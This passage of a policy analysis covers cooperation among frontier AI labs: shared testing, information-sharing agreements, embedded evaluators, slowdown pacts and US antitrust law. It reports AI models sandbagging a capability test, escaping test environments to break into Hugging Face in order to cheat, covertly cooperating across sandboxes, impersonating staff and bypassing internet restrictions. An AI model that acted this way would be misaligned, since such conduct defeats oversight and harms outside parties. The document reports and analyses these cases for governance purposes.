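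Even with full access, a rival lab's tests can mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. In one scenario, OpenAI told o3 that its capabilities were being tested and led it to expect that it would lose some of its knowledge if it scored high. In its written reasoning, o3 planned to get several questions wrong on purpose. This was an artificial stress test, and OpenAI cautions that such results don't represent ordinary use. Still, a model that hides its abilities from its own developer could also hide them from a second lab.

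The two labs remained competitors throughout. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reported that Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude shortly after the research, claiming that OpenAI had broken a ban on using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI said the events were unrelated, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

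Bowman and colleagues expect closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because these exercises take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They think publishing tests for anyone to use may be more practical.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Some AI labs already have a standing arrangement for sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum described the arrangement in March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members can tell each other about flaws in their models, such as jailbreaks; attempts to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

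Labs share information voluntarily and, so far, only with other Forum members. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the information, all related to safety or security. For example, a lab may use a rival's warning to improve its own safeguards or design an evaluation, but not to build a more capable product. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, so they are left out. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies.

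Most of the evidence that members use the agreement comes from the Forum itself. In February 2026 it reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. It also reported that they had used the agreement to develop guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or harmful ends. In May it said that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gave no number or examples. Felstead noted in 2025 that very few details were public, so outsiders have little basis for judging the claim.

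The clearest outside evidence concerns a threat to the labs' profits. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to detect competitors who train imitation models on the outputs of American ones. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. According to an anonymous source, US officials think such copying costs the labs billions of dollars a year in profit. The labs also warn that copies may lack safeguards, which would endanger other people. But the labs' loss share is high here, so their cooperation is unsurprising.

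The Forum acknowledges that sharing soon loses its value when companies fear penalties, lawsuits or helping competitors. It therefore wants to keep sharing between companies separate from incident reporting, meaning formal notice to a public authority. It argues that companies would tell their rivals less if telling them about a near miss also created a duty to tell a regulator. That seems likely, though the separation also suits the Forum's members because the public never sees what they share.

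### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a supposedly secure environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fox Business' *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control* reported that, according to OpenAI, the model involved expected to find solutions there that would help it cheat on the test. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

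There seem to have been earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, says the trouble began two months earlier, when models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission. It adds that an OpenAI team noticed agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) communicating between test environments that should have been separate. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports that the agents were working together before the attack.

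OpenAI's disclosure prompted others. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that developers quickly identified similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms. Anthropic revealed that its models had also got into outside organisations' systems during tests, though they had not technically escaped, because someone had accidentally given them internet access. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found cases of its models going beyond the intended limits of a test. By 19 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), every major lab had reported a cyber incident.

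An earlier warning would probably have helped the other labs. They found their own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to look, so a private notice in May could have started the search two months sooner. It might also have led them to check whether their test machines had an unintended internet connection. Outside firms that test models for several labs could have applied the lesson to all their clients.

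Sharing would have been less likely to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. If the campaign group's account is right, OpenAI had signs of the problem for two months and the attack still happened. Another lab with the same information could have urged OpenAI to stop but could not have forced it to. Hugging Face was not a member of the Forum, so the sharing agreement did not cover it. The agreement had been in force for more than a year by then, but the Forum publishes so little about its exchanges that outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used it to warn anyone.

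These incidents also show that testing can affect people outside the labs. When a model gets out of a test, some of the damage falls on the owners of the systems it reaches, who had no say in the precautions. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes another case in October, when agents in an outside evaluation probed the research organisation's website and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data. Labs that agree to do more testing could therefore expose outsiders to more of this risk unless they also agree to contain the tests properly.

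Some companies want a broader exchange than the Forum's. On 4 August an NVIDIA-led alliance of more than 120 organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reported that participants would describe incidents and near misses in confidence and promptly notify any organisation affected. The proposal emphasises learning over blame or enforcement. Jacob Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, expects near misses to be the most valuable material because companies never publish them. Near misses are also the easiest to conceal, so SAFE would depend heavily on its members' honesty.

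Even a much larger club would miss some incidents. Matias and Zhang cite June 2026 work in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a malicious program that spreads from device to device. The developer of such a model may never learn what people do with it. Matias and Zhang therefore call for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and agents.

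Existing law did not fill these gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI says that the voluntary investigations produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

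### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs are sometimes more willing to open unreleased models to an independent evaluator than to a competitor. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could also read the models' unedited reasoning, which Anthropic had not been able to do with OpenAI's models in 2025. METR states in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for this work, although companies give it free access to their models.

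After the summer's incidents, the two largest participants made further commitments. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported.

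Amodei and Altman made public promises rather than a contract with each other. The promises could still help the labs trust each other if evaluators quickly expose any secret speed-up, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested. This requires evaluators to be free to publish their findings, or at least to warn the other lab. Much of the bargaining has been over this freedom. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

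Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team must not share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. METR's presence at several labs therefore doesn't mean that information passes between them.

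Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval before it publishes. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will also pay Accenture for the evaluations. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, notes that a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

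OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

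The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The engagements are short, OpenAI limits which employees the evaluators can talk to, and no one will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but the agreed work does not include this. OpenAI replies that its procedures balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and calls the current work a first phase. By late November, then, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had only partly kept its own.

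Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three staff members for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties.

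Full access would not make the results conclusive either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to be sure test results reveal much about a model outside the test's particular settings. Stanford's Anka Reuel said evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex, especially when several agents work together, as they did before the Hugging Face attack.

The lab also decides how to respond to a critical review. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall level of risk. METR could publish this criticism, but it had no authority to make Anthropic redo the analysis or hold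 back a model.

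## Agreements to slow development

A test that shows a model is dangerous protects the public only if someone then stops work on the model. In a slowdown pact, labs promise each other to stop or slow down under agreed conditions. This is a far bigger sacrifice than exchanging tests, because labs compete on speed and one that cheats could gain a lasting lead.

### The terms of a pact

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out an early design with five steps. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development work. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. Developers then study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

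Suppose lab A finds that its new model can break into hospital networks without help. It stops developing the model and tells labs B, C and D, which stop work on models of similar ability. All four resume once they can show that their safeguards reliably block such attacks.

The scheme has four versions. In the weakest, each lab decides for itself whether to pause, and the only pressure to do so comes from the public. In the second, the labs sign an agreement. In the third, each lab has a contract with the same auditor, who tests all the models and calls the pauses. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pauses. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the features that make a private pact effective also make it legally riskier, because they are evidence of an agreement between competitors.

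A failed test is a clear trigger only if the labs have agreed beforehand on the tests and the pass marks. Even then, a leading lab has reason to argue that its model narrowly passed, while a trailing lab might welcome a failure that also stops the leaders. A model may also hide what it can do, as o3 planned to in OpenAI's stress test.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a cap on the risk itself, enforced by independent assessors, such as a rule that companies must incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month. A company that used this whole allowance every month would still incur a risk of about 11 percent over a year. The project acknowledges that such a regime would take longer to prepare and might be hard to run competently.

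The labs must also agree on which work stops. They could stop releasing new models, stop using them internally or stop training them. A ban on release alone might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that one of the two models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A ban on training alone would let labs keep using finished models to design the next generation, so much of that design work could be done by the time the pause ended.

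A pause of fixed length is easy to check but may end before anyone has solved the problem. A pause that lasts until the labs meet a safety threshold fits the problem better, but it gives every lab an interest in finding that it has met the threshold, so someone other than the labs needs to decide when work can resume. In an essay that Felstead quotes, Anthropic similarly says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

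If one lab breaks the pact, the others can resume work. This threat sustains cooperation in repeated games, so it is only as strong as the labs' expectation of future rounds. Carrying it out also exposes the public to more risk, because every lab then races. Labs could instead leave deposits with a third party and forfeit them if caught cheating. Suppose a lab would gain 2 billion dollars by cheating and inspectors have a 40 percent chance of catching it. The deposit would have to exceed 5 billion dollars for cheating to lose money on average.

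### The proposals of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In June Anthropic replaced the old promise with a conditional statement. It said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic was describing what game theorists call an assurance game, and saying that it would match its rivals' caution. But the statement is weaker than a promise. Anthropic risked little by making it while nobody could verify a pause, and a lab that secretly preferred to race could have said the same.

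The lab employees' July petition, "Pacing the Frontier", was aimed more at creating that ability to verify. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan reported that it did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told her that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

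In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that labs should slow down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

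Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these faults directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if labs use the time for safety work. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, while training and technical progress continue.

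Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has since let in. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes him calling regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. He wanted voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time to pass, but he did not claim that private agreement would be enough.

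Several rivals quickly agreed with him. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman added that companies could start without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had held back its own model because of safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*), which suggests that a company can exercise caution without a pact. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that labs use for training, had dissented two days before the essay. Parekh (2026) noted his dissent with approval in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

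President Trump rejected a slowdown on 14 September. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* reported his view that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers and that the United States should keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". A slowdown gains little if the dangers are exaggerated, and a country that slows down first could lose a great deal if he is right about the importance of winning. Both objections are serious, although the second gives China the same reason to race.

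Other critics wanted stronger measures. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. The American Conservative objected that Amodei's plan would create a cartel and burden smaller companies with rules that only established ones could afford.

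On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Gupta) reported that Amodei wanted a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build a more capable one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety research.

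A waiting period between model generations has the most effect when AI development is very fast. An automated lab that could train a new model in 30 days could produce about twelve generations a year, each helping to build the next. A 14-day wait would reduce this to about eight, and a 90-day wait to about three. If training took 180 days, the 90-day wait would only reduce the number from about 2 to 1.4. The wait would not limit how much more capable each generation was than the last, so a few large jumps could still be dangerous.

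### Pauses without a pact

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in August and September 2026 without an agreement. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. On 31 August Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

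OpenAI stopped more work in September after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported that the company would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

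These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that no lab can slow down alone. The labs lost time and, in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, a product. However, both acted after incidents involving their own models, when another failure could have done them serious damage, so their loss share was unusually high. Each lab also chose for itself what to stop and when to resume, and neither pause required a rival to act.

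In November Anthropic delayed again, postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that Amodei said no security incident had prompted this delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from work on capabilities to safety and alignment. Its shares rose about 9 percent on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors did not object.

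Anthropic's competitors did not pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) noted that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A lab that pauses alone can make its own models safer, but it gives regulators and the public little extra time if others keep advancing. Anthropic had said in June that a unilateral pause would change which lab was ahead without creating the wider deliberation it thought was missing.

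### Checking that labs have slowed down

Computing use is the easiest evidence to collect. Training a frontier model ties up many chips for a long time, and buying chips and using electricity leave records. Suppose a lab needs 100 days to train a model on all its chips. Training the same model secretly on 5 percent of them would take 2,000 days. An inspector who can account for the other 95 percent therefore has good reason to think that no secret run of that size is close to finishing.

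Computing records are much worse at revealing progress that needs little computing power. A better training method could shorten the 2,000 days, and a lab can often improve a finished model with far less computing power than it took to train. Inspectors may also know how many chips are running but not what they are doing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds that a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

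A limit on the rate of progress is harder still to check, because checking it requires a reliable measure of progress. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred pacing to a pause. Labs could also appear to slow down by submitting weaker models for measurement and keeping a stronger one private.

Inspectors inside a company can see more than those outside it. Amodei argues that embedded evaluators could check whether a lab follows the training and safety practices it claims to. AI Futures Project says that auditors enforcing a limit on self-improvement would have to work out which interactions with AI systems were automating AI research. That could be difficult, since a model might fix the same piece of code for a customer's product and for the lab's next training run.

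Inspectors' findings also need to have consequences. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Under a private pact, evaluators could tell the other labs about a breach, but the labs would have to impose any penalty themselves.

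Employees can reveal things that neither records nor inspectors would show, such as a hidden project or an order to describe research as customer service. But a lab can restrict a secret project to a few loyal employees, and others may fear for their jobs, as some at OpenAI reportedly do after its October dismissals. Staff reports may become less useful as AI systems take over more research, because fewer people will be close enough to the work to notice a breach.

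Using all three methods helps most if they fail for different reasons. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of detecting a breach, all three together would have about an 88 percent chance. But a small project with few staff, little computing power and a misleading label could escape all three. A ban on large training runs is therefore easier to verify than a ban on research.

### Developers outside the pact

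Suppose every member keeps its promise. Other developers can still continue, and how much this matters depends on the kind of danger.

*From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes an imaginary island where each resident builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so if three residents build to 3 metres and a fourth builds to 1 metre, everyone has 1 metre of protection. Economists call this kind of flood protection a weakest-link public good, because the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) applies the idea to smallpox, which remained a threat to every country until the last one had eliminated it.

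The time before someone builds a particular dangerous system depends on the fastest lab. If three labs would each take 24 months and a fourth would take 6, the world has 6 months to prepare, even if the three slower labs wait another year.

Other risks add up across developers, which makes a partial pact more useful. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10 percent. If four stop, it falls to 2 percent. A pact achieves less if the most reckless developer stays outside it, but it still removes the danger its members would have created.

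One advantage of weakest-link goods is that they give the better protected a strong reason to help the less protected, as when residents with high dikes help the one with the low dike, or rich countries help poorer ones eliminate smallpox. Labs in a pact could give outsiders safety tools or pay them to join. This is most likely to work with a developer that lacks the means to be careful, while one that sees the pause as its chance to win would want much more in return.

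Such developers may not be far behind. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, lagged the frontier by about four months. Freedom Bunker reported Amodei's view that US labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These categories overlap, since several leading Chinese developers release open models.

Suppose the leading labs freeze their capabilities for 12 months. The time outsiders take to catch up is their lag divided by their speed, where a speed of 1 is the leaders' pace before the freeze. The speeds in the table are assumptions.

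| Outsiders' speed during the freeze | Months to catch up from 4 months behind | From 6 months behind | From 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| 1/3 | 12 | 18 | 36 |

If outsiders started four months behind and kept their pace, they would catch up four months into the freeze and lead by eight months of progress at its end. The leaders could lose less by slowing down instead of stopping. If they halved their pace while outsiders continued at full pace, the four-month gap would take eight months to close.

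Outsiders may take longer if they depend on the leaders. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate, claimed that Chinese labs stay close behind American ones partly through distillation, training a model to imitate another. During a freeze, they could imitate only existing American models, so distillation might help them reach the frontier but would probably help much less in moving beyond it.

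According to Anthropic and Chhabra, who works there, Chinese labs also have less computing power. Anthropic has an interest in this account because it competes with these labs and supports tighter limits on chip exports. A freeze could also speed up labs outside the agreement if frustrated researchers or investors left the paused labs for them.

Open models create a further problem because nobody can recall them. Once people have downloaded a model, they can modify it on their own computers whatever its developer later promises. A pact that bans new open releases would still leave earlier ones in circulation.

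A US law could bind every American lab, including those that refused to join a pact, and the government has already shown that it can act quickly. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. But a US law cannot order a lab in Beijing to stop, so the calculation in the table would be the same whether all American labs froze by law or by agreement.

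A government can still influence that calculation by slowing the outsiders down. It can restrict chip exports and act against distillation, which private labs can do only to a limited extent. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that such measures, along with the existing American lead, leave enough room for reasonable precautions.

Whether that is enough time depends on how hard the safety problems are. Amodei believes an extra year or two would help greatly. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead. He therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined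 to race, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

### Agreements between states

Governments can regulate companies at home, but no government above them can enforce their promises to each other, so they are in much the same position as labs making a private agreement. Barrett argues that treaties must be self-enforcing, meaning that countries must find it in their interest to join and comply. States have stronger penalties than labs, such as trade restrictions, but each state has to decide whether to use them.

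Parties to an agreement to slow development also need to see whether the others comply. The New Indian Express compares AI with nuclear weapons. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect. Amodei's model for a speed limit on AI self-improvement is the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those agreements limited missiles that satellites could count, but satellites cannot measure how quickly an AI system is improving.

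Amodei proposes four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The lower levels are more realistic because they demand less and because neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons, but most of the AI race would continue under them.

His wish to restrict China's access to chips could make the higher levels harder to reach. The Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, called his September essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. A model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, helps explain the difficulty. In one of its cases, the leader pauses while the country behind it rushes to overtake. This situation ends when the trailing country comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, but not when its chip supply is reduced. That suggests sharing evidence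 of danger with China could do more than a chip ban to make a pause possible, although chip limits could still provide more time if talks failed.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks persuasion must be backed by pressure. He argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both sides. On this view, chip controls are useful partly because the United States could offer to relax them. China has less reason to slow down if the United States intends to keep them permanently.

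Talks between the United States and China have begun with sharing information. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the reporting channel in his second essay. The channel could help each government recognise a danger that threatens both, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

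A wider group met remotely on 9 November at the invitation of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Libnanews (2026) reported that seven companies signed the resulting Paris call, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. They promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. The call also supports independent tests for malicious use and loss of control, with a public directory of non-sensitive results.

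The governments did not all want the same system. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a priority of his country's G20 presidency in 2027 and wants international standards. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. The call remains open to new supporters. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties. The companies have promised to have a means of stopping their models, but they have not agreed when they would have to use it.

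## What antitrust law lets labs agree on

Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser can make almost any bargain because they aren't competitors. Frontier labs sell similar products to the same customers, and firms that agree to compete less can usually charge more or offer less. Antitrust law therefore restricts what competitors may agree on, so even private bargaining between labs depends on public law. An agreement to slow down could be illegal even if it would benefit almost everyone.

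### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long held that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in a guide to AI pacing agreements.

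Courts have two ways of deciding what is unreasonable. They condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or restrict output. If four bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves, they can't defend the agreement by showing that their customers eat too much bread. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If the same bakeries jointly tested a new kind of oven, a court would ask how the project affected the market for bread, and would probably allow it.

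Either way, section 1 requires an agreement, so a lab that pauses on its own does not breach it. Felstead uses OpenAI's charter to show how a lab's own promise can verge on an agreement. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Carrying out the promise might therefore create an illegal agreement to restrict output.

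Labs would probably defend a pact by arguing that it makes people safer. The Supreme Court limited that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead takes the decision to mean that Congress has already chosen competition, so courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry.

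Safety arguments can still help labs if they are also arguments about competition. Customers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is, as Askell and colleagues pointed out, so labs could argue that a common test lets customers compare products and choose the safer one. Labs would have much more trouble arguing that they should compete less because competition makes them careless.

This rule suits catastrophic risks poorly, because most of the people a pact would protect are not the labs' customers. A court would count what subscribers lose when a new model arrives late, but might not count the lives that the delay saves among everyone else. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by dangerous test results, because the risks are so large and fall on outsiders, but a lab's lawyers could not count on that leniency.

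### Four agreements in rising order of risk

Sharing threat data carries the least antitrust risk of the agreements that labs have discussed. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

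Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models resembles a threat indicator, but it is less clear whether the exemption would cover a finding that a model hides its abilities from testers. Felstead thinks some research sharing between labs might fall within the Act's wording, but prefers an express exemption for AI.

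A useful warning can reveal more than rivals need to know. Suppose a lab tells its rivals that the model it plans to release in March has learned to escape from test machines. The rivals need to know how the model escaped, but not its release date, which could help them time their own releases. Regulators pay attention to such exchanges. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have begun working together against companies that copy their models. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on that case but said his team monitored this area.

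Common tests carry somewhat more risk, though courts would probably judge them under the rule of reason. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each could still decide what to release. Problems are more likely if labs design a test that suits their own models or exclude competitors from the benefits. *The "Safety" Cartel*, by the newsletter AI Central, gives the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Members share security information and get access to a preview of Mythos that others cannot use. The newsletter cites an analysis in ProMarket arguing that the arrangement could breach section 1. Excluding outsiders makes a club good easier to provide privately, but it could also attract an antitrust case.

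Common release thresholds go further because they affect when products reach the market. Suppose four labs agree not to release any model that can break into hospital networks until its safeguards block 99 percent of attempts. Holland & Knight describe similar "capability checkpoints" and warn that coordinating on them invites antitrust scrutiny. The labs could argue that they were setting a minimum quality standard, but each would have given up the freedom to release a model its customers might want. A threshold can also keep out smaller rivals. If proving that a model meets it costs 20 million dollars, a large lab can easily pay, but a start-up may give up. AI Central points out that a company helping to set a threshold gains influence over whether a competitor's model can pass it.

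A joint slowdown carries the most antitrust risk, because it looks like an ordinary agreement to restrict output. Holland & Knight think a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement if a court decides that its only purpose is to restrict output. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, pauses that each lab chooses for itself raise little legal concern, but a signed pact could be illegal per se. Felstead considers separate contracts with a shared auditor easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. The labs would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and set their release dates separately, but that would do little to slow the race between them.

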